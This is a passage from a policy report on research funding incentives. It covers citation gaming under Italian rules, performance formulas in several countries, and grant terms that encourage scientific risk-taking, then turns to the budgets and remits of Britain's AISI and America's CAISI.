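The question still matters for AI safety institutes. Research on whether a model might deceive its operators draws on computer science, security and psychology, so it doesn't fit neatly into a list of journals sorted by discipline. Publication counts can also miss important support work. *Science of science* gives the example of someone who publishes nothing but maintains equipment or software that many colleagues depend on. At a testing institute, this might be the engineer who keeps the evaluation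 software running.

### Raising the score without better research

The most detailed evidence of gaming comes from Italy. Since reforms in 2010, academics there have needed a national qualification to become associate or full professors. Candidates in the sciences had to pass two of three thresholds, based on their articles, their citations and their h-index (the largest number h such that h of their papers have at least h citations each). Self-citations counted, so scientists could raise both their citation count and their h-index by citing their own earlier papers.

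Researchers can also agree to cite one another, which is harder to detect. Baccini and colleagues looked for signs of both practices in national totals. Their measure, "inwardness", is the percentage of a country's citations that come from papers with an author in the same country. If Italian papers receive 1,000 citations, 300 of them from Italy, inwardness is 30%. If Italians then cite one another 100 more times, it rises to 400 out of 1,100, or 36%.

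A comparison of the G10 group of wealthy countries from 2000 to 2016 found that Italy's inwardness, the share of its citations that come from its own papers, rose after the new rules and became the highest in the group, both overall and in most fields. International collaboration tends to raise inwardness because, when a paper has Italian and French authors, later citations from either country count as domestic for both. Italy had the lowest rate of international collaboration in the group, which makes its high score more suspicious.

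National totals cannot show whether any particular citation was strategic, and Italian researchers may have had other reasons to cite one another more. Two smaller studies, summarised by Baccini and colleagues, make gaming a more likely explanation. Seeber and colleagues found that self-citation rose significantly among scientists who needed to pass the thresholds for a job or promotion, and Scarpa and colleagues found an unusual peak among engineers in 2013, when the second round of the qualification took place. These studies are good evidence that people game rules that decide their own careers. They are weaker evidence about funding formulas, which pay institutions, unless managers use the formula to judge individuals, as they often did in Norway.

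A different study did look at the rules for institutions, in Italy's national assessment of research from 2004 to 2010. The assessment asked universities to submit three pieces of work for each professor. A university gained one point for each excellent piece and lost half a point for each missing one, so it lost 1.5 points for a professor with nothing to submit. If productive colleagues added that professor's name to three excellent papers they did not need for their own submissions, the university would gain 3 points instead, without anyone doing more research.

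Abramo, D'Angelo and Di Costa (2018), in *When research assessment exercises leave room for opportunistic behavior by the subjects*, followed 20,512 science professors to see whether this happened. They identified those who had published nothing in 2004–10 and then started publishing in 2012–16. At a number of universities, an unusually high share of these professors' papers had only colleagues from the same university as co-authors. People lending their names would produce this pattern, but so would lapsed researchers returning to work with nearby colleagues. In any case, the share of professors without publications fell only from 5.9% to 5.5%, although the later period was two years shorter.

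Because the REF gave credit for the past publications of current staff, many British departments tried to raise their scores by hiring productive researchers shortly before an assessment, a practice that Checchi, Malgarini and Sarlo call notorious. The country gets no extra research when a professor moves from Leeds to Bristol. The move may still be useful if it brings good people together, so the practice is harder to condemn than false authorship.

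Some changes that look like responses to a funding formula may be unrelated to it. Italy's research assessment rewarded universities for international links, and Italian researchers wrote more papers with foreign colleagues afterwards. *The impact of Italian performance-based research funding systems* compared this trend with that in the rest of the world over 14 years, but did not establish whether the assessment caused the increase, because international collaboration was growing everywhere.

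### What formulas do well

Performance formulas often replace worse funding systems. Until 2009, the Italian government based universities' core funding on their size and subjects, so good research earned a university no extra money. When a formula is published, a small or unfashionable institution can see why it received its funding and what would earn it more.

Smaller institutions have gained from performance formulas. In 1999, publications determined how about 10% of Australia's main research fund was distributed, but more than half the universities earned over 10% of their allocation that way, and one earned more than 40%. The old research universities relied more on grants, and their share from publications was at or below the average. In Norway, some money moved from large universities to smaller institutions because the smaller ones increased their publications faster. This benefits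 governments that want research outside a few famous universities.

The gain in quality is less certain. Checchi, Malgarini and Sarlo found the largest increases in output in the humanities and social sciences, which in many countries had less contact with international debates. Systems based on expert panels raised output in these fields by more than a third on average. Under systems based on counts, citations per paper rose in agriculture, medicine and the social sciences. These findings support the view that formulas help most where nobody had previously checked what academics were doing, but they are weaker support for using formulas where colleagues already read and criticise one another's work.

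Funding universities by rank may also send money to the wrong people. In Italy, a small number of scientists produce much of each university's research, and performance varies more within universities than between them. *The dangers of performance-based research funding in non-competitive higher education systems* (2018) argues that a formula that pays whole universities therefore rewards weak researchers at good universities and penalises strong ones at poor universities. Collecting the data also costs money, and Central Queensland University told the Australian government that it spent more on reporting its publications than it earned from them. But formulas are cheaper than having everyone compete with project proposals, according to a study of Britain and Italy by Geuna and Piolatto.

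Few of these advantages would carry over to AISI. It has no rivals for its budget, so it has less need of a rule for dividing funds fairly. Many of its staff are specialists who already care about their standing among other researchers, and formulas seem to affect such people least. A formula might make more sense for dividing AISI's grants among outside research teams, because there are many applicants and some are little known.

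### Why governments change or drop their formulas

The Australian government almost ended its publication count in 1999. A ministerial paper said that the count had probably stimulated "an increased volume of publication at the expense of quality" and proposed removing it. The committee representing university vice-chancellors objected that no other quality measure could work across the whole sector. The government kept the count in its final policy. Many universities earned more than the average share of their money from publications, which may help explain why they defended it. Australia has since abandoned the system, but much later than the evidence alone would suggest.

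Norwegian researchers had published relatively little in international journals, and the government introduced its indicator to get them to publish more. Denmark copied the indicator without having this problem, since its research was already among the five most cited in the world. Schneider reports in *Publications or Citations* that Denmark had no clear goal for what researchers should do differently, and that some of the people involved expected the model to "cause the least damage" of the options.

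The Technical University of Denmark complained that the new system funded quantity rather than impact. It was the most cited Danish university, so it had an interest in a citation-based formula. Schneider tested the complaint on science and technology publications from 2009 and found that the university would do well if citations decided the funding, but that it already gained the most under the publication count. He also expected a citation formula to reinforce the lead of institutions that were already ahead and to give researchers a less useful signal, because citations take years to arrive and are hard to influence directly.

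Norway introduced its publication indicator partly to raise research output. In 2014, evaluators wrote that low output was no longer such a pressing problem. The remaining weakness, they wrote, was the limited impact of Norwegian research, and a publication count might not be the right tool to fix it. They also found that the indicator's objectives had never been clearly stated, so people disagreed about whether it was working because they disagreed about its purpose. Norway removed it from university funding in 2025.

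AISI could run into the same difficulty if a government gave it a numerical target. A target for the number of models tested might have been useful in 2023, when the new institute had to prove that it could test any. After that, the harder task was to find out whether the tests missed anything important. Counting models would not help with that, but officials would by then have several years of figures to compare and a reason to keep collecting them.

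## How funding terms affect scientific risk-taking

Scientists may take more or less risk depending on how long a grant lasts, whether they can change plans and what happens after a failure, even if the amount of money stays the same. The best evidence comes from an American charity that gives outstanding biologists long, flexible support and judges them strictly only after several years. These biologists explored more than similar scientists on government grants and had many more major successes, though part of the difference may come from how the charity chose them. There is much less evidence that longer or freer funding helps by itself.

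### How researchers measure risk

Economists call research risky if its results vary widely. *Do Funding Agencies Select and Enable Risky Research* (Veugelers, Wang and Stephan, 2022) describes it as research that can produce exceptional "hits" as well as "flops". Suppose ten safe projects each lead to a paper with 10 citations, while nine of ten risky projects lead to nothing and the tenth leads to a paper with 100. Both groups earn 100 citations, but a funder who looked at one risky project at a time would see a failure nine times out of ten.

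Failures are hard to count because scientists seldom publish them. Many studies therefore use novelty as a stand-in for risk, and measure it from the references in published papers. If a paper cites two journals that no earlier paper had cited together, it probably combines ideas from separate areas. This measure is crude, because a chemist could do a new kind of experiment and cite the same journals as everyone else, and an author can cite an odd mixture of journals without having a new idea.

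Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against novelty in science*, tested whether novelty in this sense is related to risk. According to their VoxEU summary, they counted 14 years of citations to about 1.06 million articles from 2001, only 11% of which combined journals in a new way. Citation counts varied more among the "highly novel" articles, the top 1% in each field, than among articles with no new combination. The highly novel articles also had 40% higher odds of becoming one of the most-cited 1% of papers, but that would raise a 1% chance to only about 1.4%.

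Novel papers also take longer to be recognized. In the first couple of years, highly novel papers were less likely than others to be among the most cited. Their advantage appeared in the fourth year and then grew, while moderately novel papers took at least nine years to gain one. The extra citations came from other fields, not the authors' own. Highly novel papers appeared in journals with impact factors (average citations per article) 18% lower. A funder that decides on renewal after three years, and relies on citations or famous journals, will therefore tend to undervalue novel work.

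### Why tolerating early failure can help

In *Motivating Innovation*, Manso (2011) studies the choice between a familiar method and an untried one. The untried method will probably do worse at first, but trying it lets the researcher learn whether to keep using it or return to the old one. Manso concludes that the best contract for such exploration tolerates or even rewards early failure and pays for long-term success. Job security, timely feedback and a funder that commits to a long-term plan are also essential.

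An example with invented numbers shows why. A researcher works for two periods. The standard method succeeds half the time. The new method has a 36% chance of being sound, in which case it always succeeds, and otherwise it always fails. If she tries the new method first and switches to the standard one only if it fails, she can expect 0.36 successes in the first period and 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.68 in the second. Her expected total is 1.04, slightly more than the 1.00 she could expect from using the standard method in both periods. The table shows her expected reward if each success that counts is worth one unit.

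| Rule | Standard method | New method first |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for success in either period | 1.00 | 1.04 |
| The same, but the grant ends if the first period fails | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Reward for success in the second period only | 0.50 | 0.68 |

Under the first rule, exploring pays slightly more on average but raises the chance of ending with nothing from 25% to 32%, which could put off a cautious researcher. The threat of losing the grant makes the standard method the better choice. Paying only for later success makes the new method clearly better, because an early failure doesn't reduce her pay. A fixed salary would also remove the penalty for failure, but it would give her no financial reason to look hard for a better method.

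She needs feedback to know when to switch. If she did not learn the first result until the end, she could not go back to the standard method after a failure, and the new method would bring only 0.72 successes in total.

Holmström and Milgrom's model supports weak rewards when important work is hard to measure. Manso's model suggests that strong rewards can encourage exploration if they come late enough. For this to work, someone must be able to recognise long-term success, and the funder must keep its promise even when ending the grant early looks sensible. A private foundation can keep such a promise more easily than a government that approves funding one year at a time.

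### A test with a lemonade stand

*Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* (Ederer and Manso, 2013) tested the model in a laboratory at Harvard Business School. Each subject ran a computerised lemonade stand for 20 periods, choosing its location, its price, and the lemonade's colour, sugar and lemon content. In a letter, the previous manager described a recipe that worked well in the business district and mentioned never having tried another location. The most profitable location was the school, where customers wanted cheap, sweet, pink lemonade instead of the expensive, sour, green kind in the letter. Subjects who moved there had to change the recipe substantially just to match their old profits.

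The researchers randomly assigned subjects to payment schemes. The five main groups had 293 members in total.

| Payment | Share who found the best location |
|---|---|
| Half the profits from periods 11–20 | 80% |
| Fixed wage | 60% |
| Half the profits from all 20 periods | 40% |
| Half the profits from periods 11–20, but the game ends after period 10 if profits are too low | 45% |
| The same, with compensation if the game ends early | 65% |

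Subjects who earned a share of all their profits tended to adjust the old recipe. In the first ten periods they chose a new location about half the time, compared with 82% for those paid only on later profits. Subjects on a fixed wage were fairly willing to try other locations but less careful about it. Only 55% kept a proper record of their choices and profits, compared with 82% of those paid only on later profits. The difference in success between subjects on a fixed wage and those who shared in all profits could be due to chance.

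The threat of an early end did a lot of harm, even though subjects could have earned enough to continue by following the letter. Compensation of only $2.50 reversed more than half of that harm.

This is good causal evidence, but the experiment was designed so that exploring was worthwhile, and scientists have no such guarantee. Most untried ideas may be worse than the standard ones, in which case a contract that encourages exploration could waste money. The sessions also lasted about an hour and paid $24 on average, so nobody was risking a career. Huang (2025), in *Replication of “Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?”*, registered a repeat of the experiment with at least 379 subjects in Shanghai and 144 in Massachusetts. The trial registry still listed it as under way in March 2026.

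### Howard Hughes investigators and government grantees

The main evidence from working scientists concerns American biologists. Most depend on the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's funder of medical research. Its standard grant pays for a specific project for three to five years, and reviewers may refuse to renew it if the results disappoint them. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private non-profit organisation, appoints scientists as "investigators", usually for five years at first, while they stay at their universities. It funds "people, not projects", so investigators can drop an idea that isn't working. They get detailed advice from leading scientists and, if HHMI ends the appointment, two more years of support while they look for other funding.

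HHMI's terms resemble the ones Manso recommends. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) examined whether HHMI applied them in practice. About 15% of investigators lost their appointment at the first review, and 28% of the rest lost it at the second. Publishing more papers, or more highly cited ones, improved an investigator's chances at the second review but made no clear difference at the first.

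The researchers could not assign scientists to funders at random and had no data on the people HHMI had turned down. They compared 73 investigators appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes in the same fields, who still needed NIH grants to continue their work. To make the groups more alike, they estimated each scientist's chance of an HHMI appointment from highly cited papers, NIH funding, sex, type of laboratory and other characteristics, then gave more weight to prize winners with a higher estimated chance. A prize winner with a 50% chance counted nine times as much as one with a 10% chance. After dropping 49 scientists who had no close counterpart in the other group, the researchers compared how much each group's output changed after the appointments.

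HHMI investigators' total output rose by 39% relative to a comparison group of prize winners. The number of their papers in the most-cited 5% rose by 55%, and the number in the most-cited 1% almost doubled. Judging by the keywords on their papers, the investigators also moved further from their earlier topics and worked on newer ones, and a wider range of journals cited their work. When they applied for NIH grants, reviewers gave them worse scores than they gave the prize winners.

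The evidence that the investigators failed more often is weaker. They published about 35% more papers that did worse than their own least successful earlier paper, which the authors interpret as a sign of riskier work. But their total output grew by about as much, so these papers probably made up about the same share of their work as before. The investigators may still have had more projects that never led to a paper, which a count of publications would miss.

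For three years after the appointments, the two groups published at about the same rate. The investigators pulled ahead only after four or five years, so a funder that had compared the groups after three years would have concluded that the extra freedom made no difference.

The main reason for doubt is selection, because HHMI's committee was looking for people about to do something remarkable and might have spotted promise that did not yet show in their publications. However, universities nominated the candidates, so adventurous scientists could not simply apply, and the HHMI investigators and the comparison scientists had worked on similarly novel topics beforehand. Selection is therefore less likely to explain the whole effect, but it can't be ruled out.

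Even if the programme caused the gains, the study cannot show which part of it was responsible, because HHMI investigators received feedback, a lenient first review, freedom to change topic and generous budgets all at once. Per dollar, they published no more than NIH scientists did. The appointment may also have attracted better students. On average, each investigator trained about one future winner of the early-career prizes, five times as many as scientists in the comparison group did.

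Some scientists take risks whatever their funding terms. In 1980 NIH reviewers advised Mario Capecchi to drop a plan to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells, but he spent most of the grant on it anyway and shared a Nobel Prize for the work in 2007. Azoulay and colleagues tell this story to show how the NIH system discouraged ambitious work, but it also shows that NIH gave a determined scientist some room to ignore its advice.

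### Core and competitive grants in Japan

Few scientists get terms like HHMI's. Most rely on competitive grants, core funding or a mixture, and Japanese professors have long had both. Around 2000, a professor in Japan and a few junior colleagues typically shared a core research allowance of roughly $25,000 a year and could also compete for project grants. For *Funding model and creativity in science* (2018), Wang, Lee and Walsh asked 1,399 academics how they had paid for the research behind a particular paper published between 2001 and 2006. They scored each paper's novelty by how rarely other papers cited the same pairs of journals together.

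In one study, projects that got at least a quarter of their money from outside sources produced papers that were more novel than those from projects that relied on core funding. The difference was modest, at about a sixth of a standard deviation (a measure of the usual spread between papers). The researchers had expected competitive funding to make research more conventional.

The advantage of competitive funding did not extend to everyone. Senior researchers' papers scored 0.60 points higher on the novelty scale with competitive funding than with core funding, but assistant professors' papers scored 0.34 points lower. Women's papers were also more novel with core funding. Reviewers may accept an odd idea from a famous professor but demand something safer from a newcomer. Newcomers may also stick more closely to what they promised because they need the next grant.

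To separate these explanations, Wang, Lee and Walsh compared projects that went as planned with projects that changed course. Winning the grant probably did not affect the novelty of projects that followed their original plan, so any difference in those projects should come mainly from the panel's choice of ideas. Competitive funding was linked to greater novelty in these projects too, which suggests that panels picked more novel ideas. For junior researchers, though, it was linked to less novelty, and more strongly in projects that changed course. They acknowledge that this method depends on "perhaps heroic assumptions".

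The result for women is also shaky, since women led only about 5% of the papers, or some 70 in all. More fundamentally, the survey started from published papers, so it excluded every project that had produced none. Including those projects might have made competitive grants look better or worse. The difference between senior and junior researchers is still a reason to keep some core funding even where competition works well, because junior researchers can use it to test ideas that no panel would yet support.

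### A high-risk funder with cautious panels

The European Union founded the European Research Council (ERC) in 2007 to support "high risk/high gain" research. Its grants last up to five years, and an established scientist can receive up to €2.5 million. Panels of scientists have full authority over which proposals to fund.

Veugelers, Wang and Stephan studied a sample of about 10,000 applications from 2007 to 2013. In the final version of their paper, *Do funding agencies select and enable novel research* (2025), they report that applicants who had recently published highly novel work were less likely to win a grant than those who had not. The difference was largest for early-career applicants and those outside the top host institutions, and it also applied to applicants with excellent publication records.

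Winning a grant seemed to make early-career researchers more likely than unsuccessful applicants to publish highly novel work. Part of the difference arose because the unsuccessful applicants became more conventional. Veugelers and colleagues cautiously suggest that these applicants had learned that novelty is not rewarded. If so, a grant competition can make the applicants it rejects more cautious in their research, and an evaluation that followed only the winners would miss this. The grants had no clear effect on established scientists, who may already have had enough security.

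The panels' procedure may explain some of the penalty. In their 2022 working paper, Veugelers and colleagues point out that panels usually discuss proposals until they agree, which disadvantages ideas that divide opinion. If three reviewers score one proposal 7, 7 and 7 and another 10, 10 and 1, the averages are the same, but the first is much easier to agree on. They also describe an experiment at Harvard Medical School in which reviewers gave worse ratings to more novel proposals. Each ERC panel also had 100 to 200 applications to assess in the first round, and Science|Business reported the researchers' view that overwhelmed panels were taking shortcuts. Journal rankings and recent citations are quick to check, but they undervalue novel work.

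The council's president, Maria Leptin, replied in Science|Business that the measure captured only one kind of novelty and that the researchers had not seen the proposals. These are fair objections, since a scientist with a novel past may propose something ordinary. The final paper's title refers to "novel" research, where the working paper's had "risky". Leptin thought the problem came partly from projects that cross disciplines, which need more than one panel to judge them. But she also agreed that judging feasibility had worked against high-risk projects, and said the council had removed this criterion from the first step of its evaluation. The study's data end in 2013, so they cannot show whether this helped.

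*Does It Pay to Do Novel Science?* (Ayoubi, Pezzoni and Visentin, 2021) examined every application to a Swiss programme for ambitious collaborative research. Scientists with a record of novel work were more likely to apply, but they received lower ratings and won fewer grants. This supports the idea that evaluators are part of what limits scientific risk-taking, since a funder can attract adventurous scientists by calling for ambitious work and still turn them away.

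### Programme managers with their own budgets

A funder could bypass review panels instead of improving them. The United States set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency, now called DARPA, in 1958, and agencies that copy it are often called ARPA-type agencies. They hire programme managers for a few years and let them choose projects, set milestones and move money away from work that is going badly. Britain's ARIA works similarly. A proposal that divides opinion has a better chance under this system because only one manager has to back it.

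ARPA-type agencies tolerate failure differently from HHMI. The manager can accept several failures if another project succeeds, but the team whose project fails may lose its funding. In the lemonade experiment, a similar threat made people more cautious. An agency could reduce this effect by giving teams some money to wind down, as HHMI does, or by letting them switch to another idea within the same programme.

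Supporters of letting managers choose projects usually point to famous successes, such as ARPANET, the computer network that led to the internet. These successes show that the approach can work, but not how often, because failed projects are soon forgotten. It would be much more informative to compare the results of similar proposals chosen by managers and by panels.

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) once let its staff fund exploratory research without sending proposals out for review. An evaluation by Wagner and Alexander, summarised by Veugelers and colleagues, found that staff routinely spent only a small part of the money available, although a number of the grants led to transformative results. NSF staff were probably more cautious than people hired by an ARPA-type agency specifically to take risks, so their behaviour may not predict what such an agency would do. But the ERC panels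 also had full authority and still penalised novelty. Freedom to take risks may have little effect if officials expect more trouble from a visible failure than credit for a surprising success.

### Who benefits, what it costs and what happens to weak performers

The HHMI study covers some of the best biologists in the United States and cautions that its results may not apply to scientists in general. The gains may be largest for able scientists who lack security, such as the early-career grantees in Europe and the assistant professors in Japan. If so, a funder would do better to offer long grants to promising newcomers than to professors with permanent jobs and several other sources of money.

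With a fixed budget, longer grants also support fewer people. A funder that has £3 million a year and pays each researcher £300,000 a year can support ten at a time. Over 15 years, it could support 50 people with three-year grants but only 30 with five-year grants. Longer grants may still be worthwhile if the funder is good at spotting talent, but a larger number of shorter grants is safer if it isn't. Detailed feedback also takes up leading scientists' time, and Azoulay and colleagues doubt that HHMI could keep up the quality if it expanded greatly.

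Long-term funding can also protect people who are doing very little. HHMI limits this risk by making its later reviews stricter, and only about 60% of the investigators in the study still had their appointments after two reviews. At the first review, its panels looked for new projects with uncertain results and did not insist on achievements. That approach is a sensible way to separate bad luck from lack of effort, but it needs reviewers who know the subject well enough to tell a bold project from a hopeless one.

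Tolerating failure helps less when the method is already known. Ederer and Manso cite a study of windscreen fitters who became more productive when their company began paying them for each piece of work. Running a standard test on a new AI model is more like fitting windscreens than like Capecchi's research, though it takes much more skill than fitting windscreens. This is another reason for an AI safety institute to fund its routine testing and its research on different terms.

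An institute that wants exploration needs to wait long enough to judge the results. AISI turned three in November 2026, and three years into their funding, HHMI's investigators had not yet outperformed the scientists they were compared with. AI experiments are often quicker than experiments on mice, so the delay may be shorter than in biology, but nobody has measured it. Reviewers could still check early on whether a team has tried something new and dropped what did not work, because neither check depends on citations.

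## How government budgets and remits steer AI safety institutes

Britain and the United States steer their AI safety institutes through official remits and the purposes they attach to money, rather than through funding formulas. Britain gives AISI large sums for broad purposes. The US government gives CAISI much less, specifies what the money is for, and has proposed to measure the results of an increase by the number of test reports published. Both governments renamed their institutes in 2025. Britain seems to have changed its description of the work more than the work itself, while the American centre gave new weight to comparing American AI with China's.

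### Britain: large sums for broad purposes

The taskforce that became AISI started with £100 million in 2023. In the June 2025 spending review, the Chancellor at the time, Rachel Reeves, pledged £240 million for AISI, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. ARIA was promised at least £1 billion. The review set day-to-day budgets for three years from April 2026 and investment budgets for four, so AISI's £240 million comes to £80 million a year over three years or £60 million a year over four.

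The extra £120 million announced in October 2026 would raise that pledge by half. HM Treasury did not say how many years the money would cover, although it promised £10 million "per year" for research on AI and jobs in the same announcement. If the £120 million is for a single year, it would more than double AISI's budget but would mainly suit computing and short contracts. Over three years, it would add £40 million a year, which AISI could use to hire people.

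The Treasury wants AISI to spend the money on testing, research and technical standards but did not tie it to any particular risk, so AISI's managers can choose between working on, for example, cyber-attacks and models that deceive their operators. The package's other security money is for more specific purposes. It includes £165 million for biological threats, £60 million for AI-based cyber defences and £70 million for a centre that will look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure.

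The government thus put £295 million into two kinds of threat and £120 million into the institute that studies AI risks in general. These sums are not strictly comparable, because medical countermeasures cost more than software tests. But they show that ministers make some of the big choices between risks before AISI's managers have any money to allocate. AISI also received at most about a sixth of the whole AI package, which *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) put at more than £700 million.

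When funding is given for broad purposes, it is harder for outsiders to see how it is spent. AISI is part of a government department and, unlike ARIA, has no separate annual accounts. An MP can easily find the headline sums but would struggle to find out how much went to routine tests and how much to exploratory research.

### The United States: a small sum with detailed instructions

For the American fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025, Congress told NIST to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and measurement, of which "up to" $10 million was to expand its AI work through the centre. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in commerce justice and science bill* quotes these figures from the explanatory statement, in which Congress sets out how it wants agencies to use their money. Because the $10 million was a maximum, NIST could give the centre less without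 departing from the instruction. Some members of Congress want to fix the centre's budget in law instead.

The centre's supporters have adapted their case to the government's priorities. In April 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, and 25 other organisations asked Congress to increase the centre's funding. Their letter mentions protecting the public from harm but gives more space to innovation and American competitiveness. This emphasis may be the best way to win funding, but it makes research with no obvious benefit to industry harder for the centre to justify.

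Agencies do not always commit all the money Congress gives them for a year. In fiscal 2025 NIST had $51.0 million for AI but committed only $38.2 million, or 75%, according to its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*. It committed about 97% of its quantum science money and 98% of its biotechnology money. The AI figure covers all of NIST's AI work, not just its AI centre, and NIST did not explain the gap. A new administration took office that year and renamed the centre, which may have slowed hiring and contracts.

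The administration also has a say after Congress votes. The timeline in *NIST Budget Update*, by NIST officials Gates and Szakal (2026), includes an executive branch review of the agency's spending plan.

For 2027 the administration asked to add $16 million to the centre's base of $11 million and to cut almost everything else in NIST's laboratories. The table shows some of the main programmes, in millions of dollars. The "base" is the 2026 budget adjusted for inflation.

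| Programme | 2027 base | 2027 request | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence, including the centre | 56.9 | 73.0 | +28% |
| Cybersecurity and privacy | 89.5 | 85.0 | −5% |
| Fundamental and applied metrology (measurement science) | 257.4 | 204.5 | −21% |
| Exploratory measurement research | 25.8 | 20.0 | −23% |
| Quantum science and technology | 91.5 | 62.0 | −32% |
| Biotechnology and biomanufacturing | 58.4 | 38.0 | −35% |

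The centre would get the whole AI increase, bringing its total to $27 million and leaving the rest of NIST's AI work at about $46 million. In June, Gates and Szakal put the centre's total at $28 million, apparently because they measured the increase from the 2026 budget before adjusting for inflation.

The biotechnology cut could affect the centre too, since its remit includes biological threats. NIST planned to keep the same number of biotechnology posts but spend less on contracts, grants and equipment. The centre could still consult NIST's biologists, who would have less money for experiments.

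NIST divided the increase into $11 million for rapid testing and $5 million for researching and publishing evaluations of frontier models. The $11 million would pay for finding out what American and foreign systems can do, where they are vulnerable and whether they threaten national security. The $5 million is also meant for "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values". Neither sum is for research on how to test for risks that current methods miss, although NIST said the increase would help it improve its testing methods.

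The increase would fund 34 new posts, including five AI research scientists, five evaluation scientists, two senior specialists in offensive cyber operations and one standards architect. None of the job titles refers to social science. Pay and benefits would take about a third of the extra money in the first year, and much of the rest would go to contracts, equipment and running costs.

### Where the 2027 request stands

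Congress had not settled the centre's 2027 budget by early December 2026, two months into the fiscal year. According to Gates and Szakal, the House of Representatives' draft would give NIST's laboratories $725.4 million, slightly less than the administration requested and well below the 2026 figure of $843.9 million. On those figures, NIST could expand the centre only by cutting other laboratory work, much as the administration had proposed.

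The bill that the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released on 12 November includes $1.1 billion for NIST as a whole, according to Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. Both chambers would give NIST more than the administration wanted, partly because the House draft keeps a programme for small manufacturers that the administration wanted to end. Neither the House figures nor the Senate summary gives a sum for the centre, so a larger total for NIST does not mean a larger budget for the centre.

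Federal agencies are running on a stopgap law that expires on 11 December. On 8 December Tom Cole, who chairs the House Appropriations Committee, proposed an extension to 19 March 2027. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026) contains full-year budgets for Congress itself, military construction and veterans, but none for the Department of Commerce, to which NIST belongs. If Congress passes the amendment, nearly half the fiscal year will be over before the centre knows its budget. Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* warns that science agencies will remain exposed to administration attempts to delay or redirect their money unless Congress adds stronger protections.

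### Counting published reports

NIST attached one performance measure to the increase, the number of "published rapid testing and evaluation reports of frontier AI models". This is the closest either government has come to setting a numerical target for its institute.

| Reports published | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the increase | 8 | 10 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Without it | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

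In 2027 the budget would be about two and a half times as large but the number of reports would only double, so the average cost per report would rise from $2.75 million to $3.4 million. The extra reports may be more thorough, or the money may also pay for things that the measure leaves out, such as guidelines and standards, tests for other government agencies that the centre can't publish, and work with a company to fix a weakness before release. The measure also doesn't reflect how good a report is or whether anyone acted on it.

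If a team discovered that a standard test badly understates what models can do, the finding would cast doubt on every earlier result from that test. But it would not add to the count of model reports unless the team wrote it up as a report on a particular model.

The measure may also influence which models the centre tests. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so the centre can test one and publish the results without the developer's agreement. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. A manager who was two reports short in August would find a Chinese open-weight model easier to report on than an unreleased American one. This would suit the centre's remit, but the government would learn less about the most capable systems.

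These numbers may have limited effect, since NIST used them to justify an increase and no rule takes money away from the centre if it misses them. In Norway, however, managers turned a measure that affected little funding into targets for individual researchers, and the centre's managers could do the same with reports.

A publication target also gives the centre an argument for publishing when officials would prefer it not to. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. With a target of eight reports, Congress would at least notice if the centre published none in a year.

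### Britain's new name

In January 2025 the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* still listed "AI safety and governance via the AI Safety Institute" among the country's strengths. A few weeks later Kyle renamed the institute. According to the government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It would add a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office (the interior ministry), and work more closely with defence scientists and the National Cyber Security Centre.

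But Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change". Ten days later he wrote, in a statement on the UK Parliament's website, that the new name better reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on". Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, also said it had concentrated on security from the start.

This was mostly true. The 2023 plan already covered weapons, cyber-attacks and loss of human control, but it also covered bias. Kyle pointed out that other teams in his department were dealing with bias, for example through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing it and discrimination. Those teams may be well suited to helping organisations use AI fairly, but they are not the government's specialists in testing new frontier models.

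AISI has continued its research on loss of human control and on persuasion since the change. In his statement, Kyle warned that risks might come "from the models themselves", not only from people who misuse them. The main visible changes are that bias is no longer a named topic and that AISI has added a team working on crime.

This evidence is limited because ministers had a reason to play down the change and a list of activities does not show how staff divide their time. A count of AISI's publications by topic before and after February 2025 would be a better test, though it would miss any bias studies that researchers decided not to propose after reading the announcement.

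### America's new name

The American change went further. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Department of Commerce wanted it to be "industry's primary point of contact" in government for testing and joint research (MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). MacKenzie's employer, Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed the change, and its president, Brad Carson, described it as a continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name. The group lobbies for the centre's funding, so it had an interest in stressing continuity.

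The centre's publications give partial support to this view. In late 2024 the American and British institutes jointly tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and then OpenAI's o1, before the companies released them. They examined potentially dangerous abilities, such as those useful for cyber-attacks. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It also measured cyber abilities and security weaknesses, but it compared DeepSeek's models with American ones on performance and cost, and checked whether DeepSeek's models repeated the Chinese Communist Party's claims.

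In the American case, the work changed as well as its description. The technical methods overlapped, but the later evaluation also addressed the commercial and political question of how Chinese AI compared with American AI. The 2027 request would increase funding for that comparison. NIST listed the analysis of frontier Chinese models among the centre's tasks and "America's technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors" among its aims.

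The new remit may not be the only cause. In January 2025 DeepSeek released a model that was much closer to the leading American models than most people had expected, and any testing body would have had good reason to examine it. Kyle also wanted the British institute to test models wherever they came from. But the Commerce Department made American competitiveness part of the purpose of its centre's tests. This gives the centre less reason to publish a finding that an American model is more dangerous than a foreign one, although nothing in its remit prevents it.

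The British government removed free speech from its institute's concerns, while the American government asked for money to promote AI that protects free speech.

### What it costs to make scientists change topic

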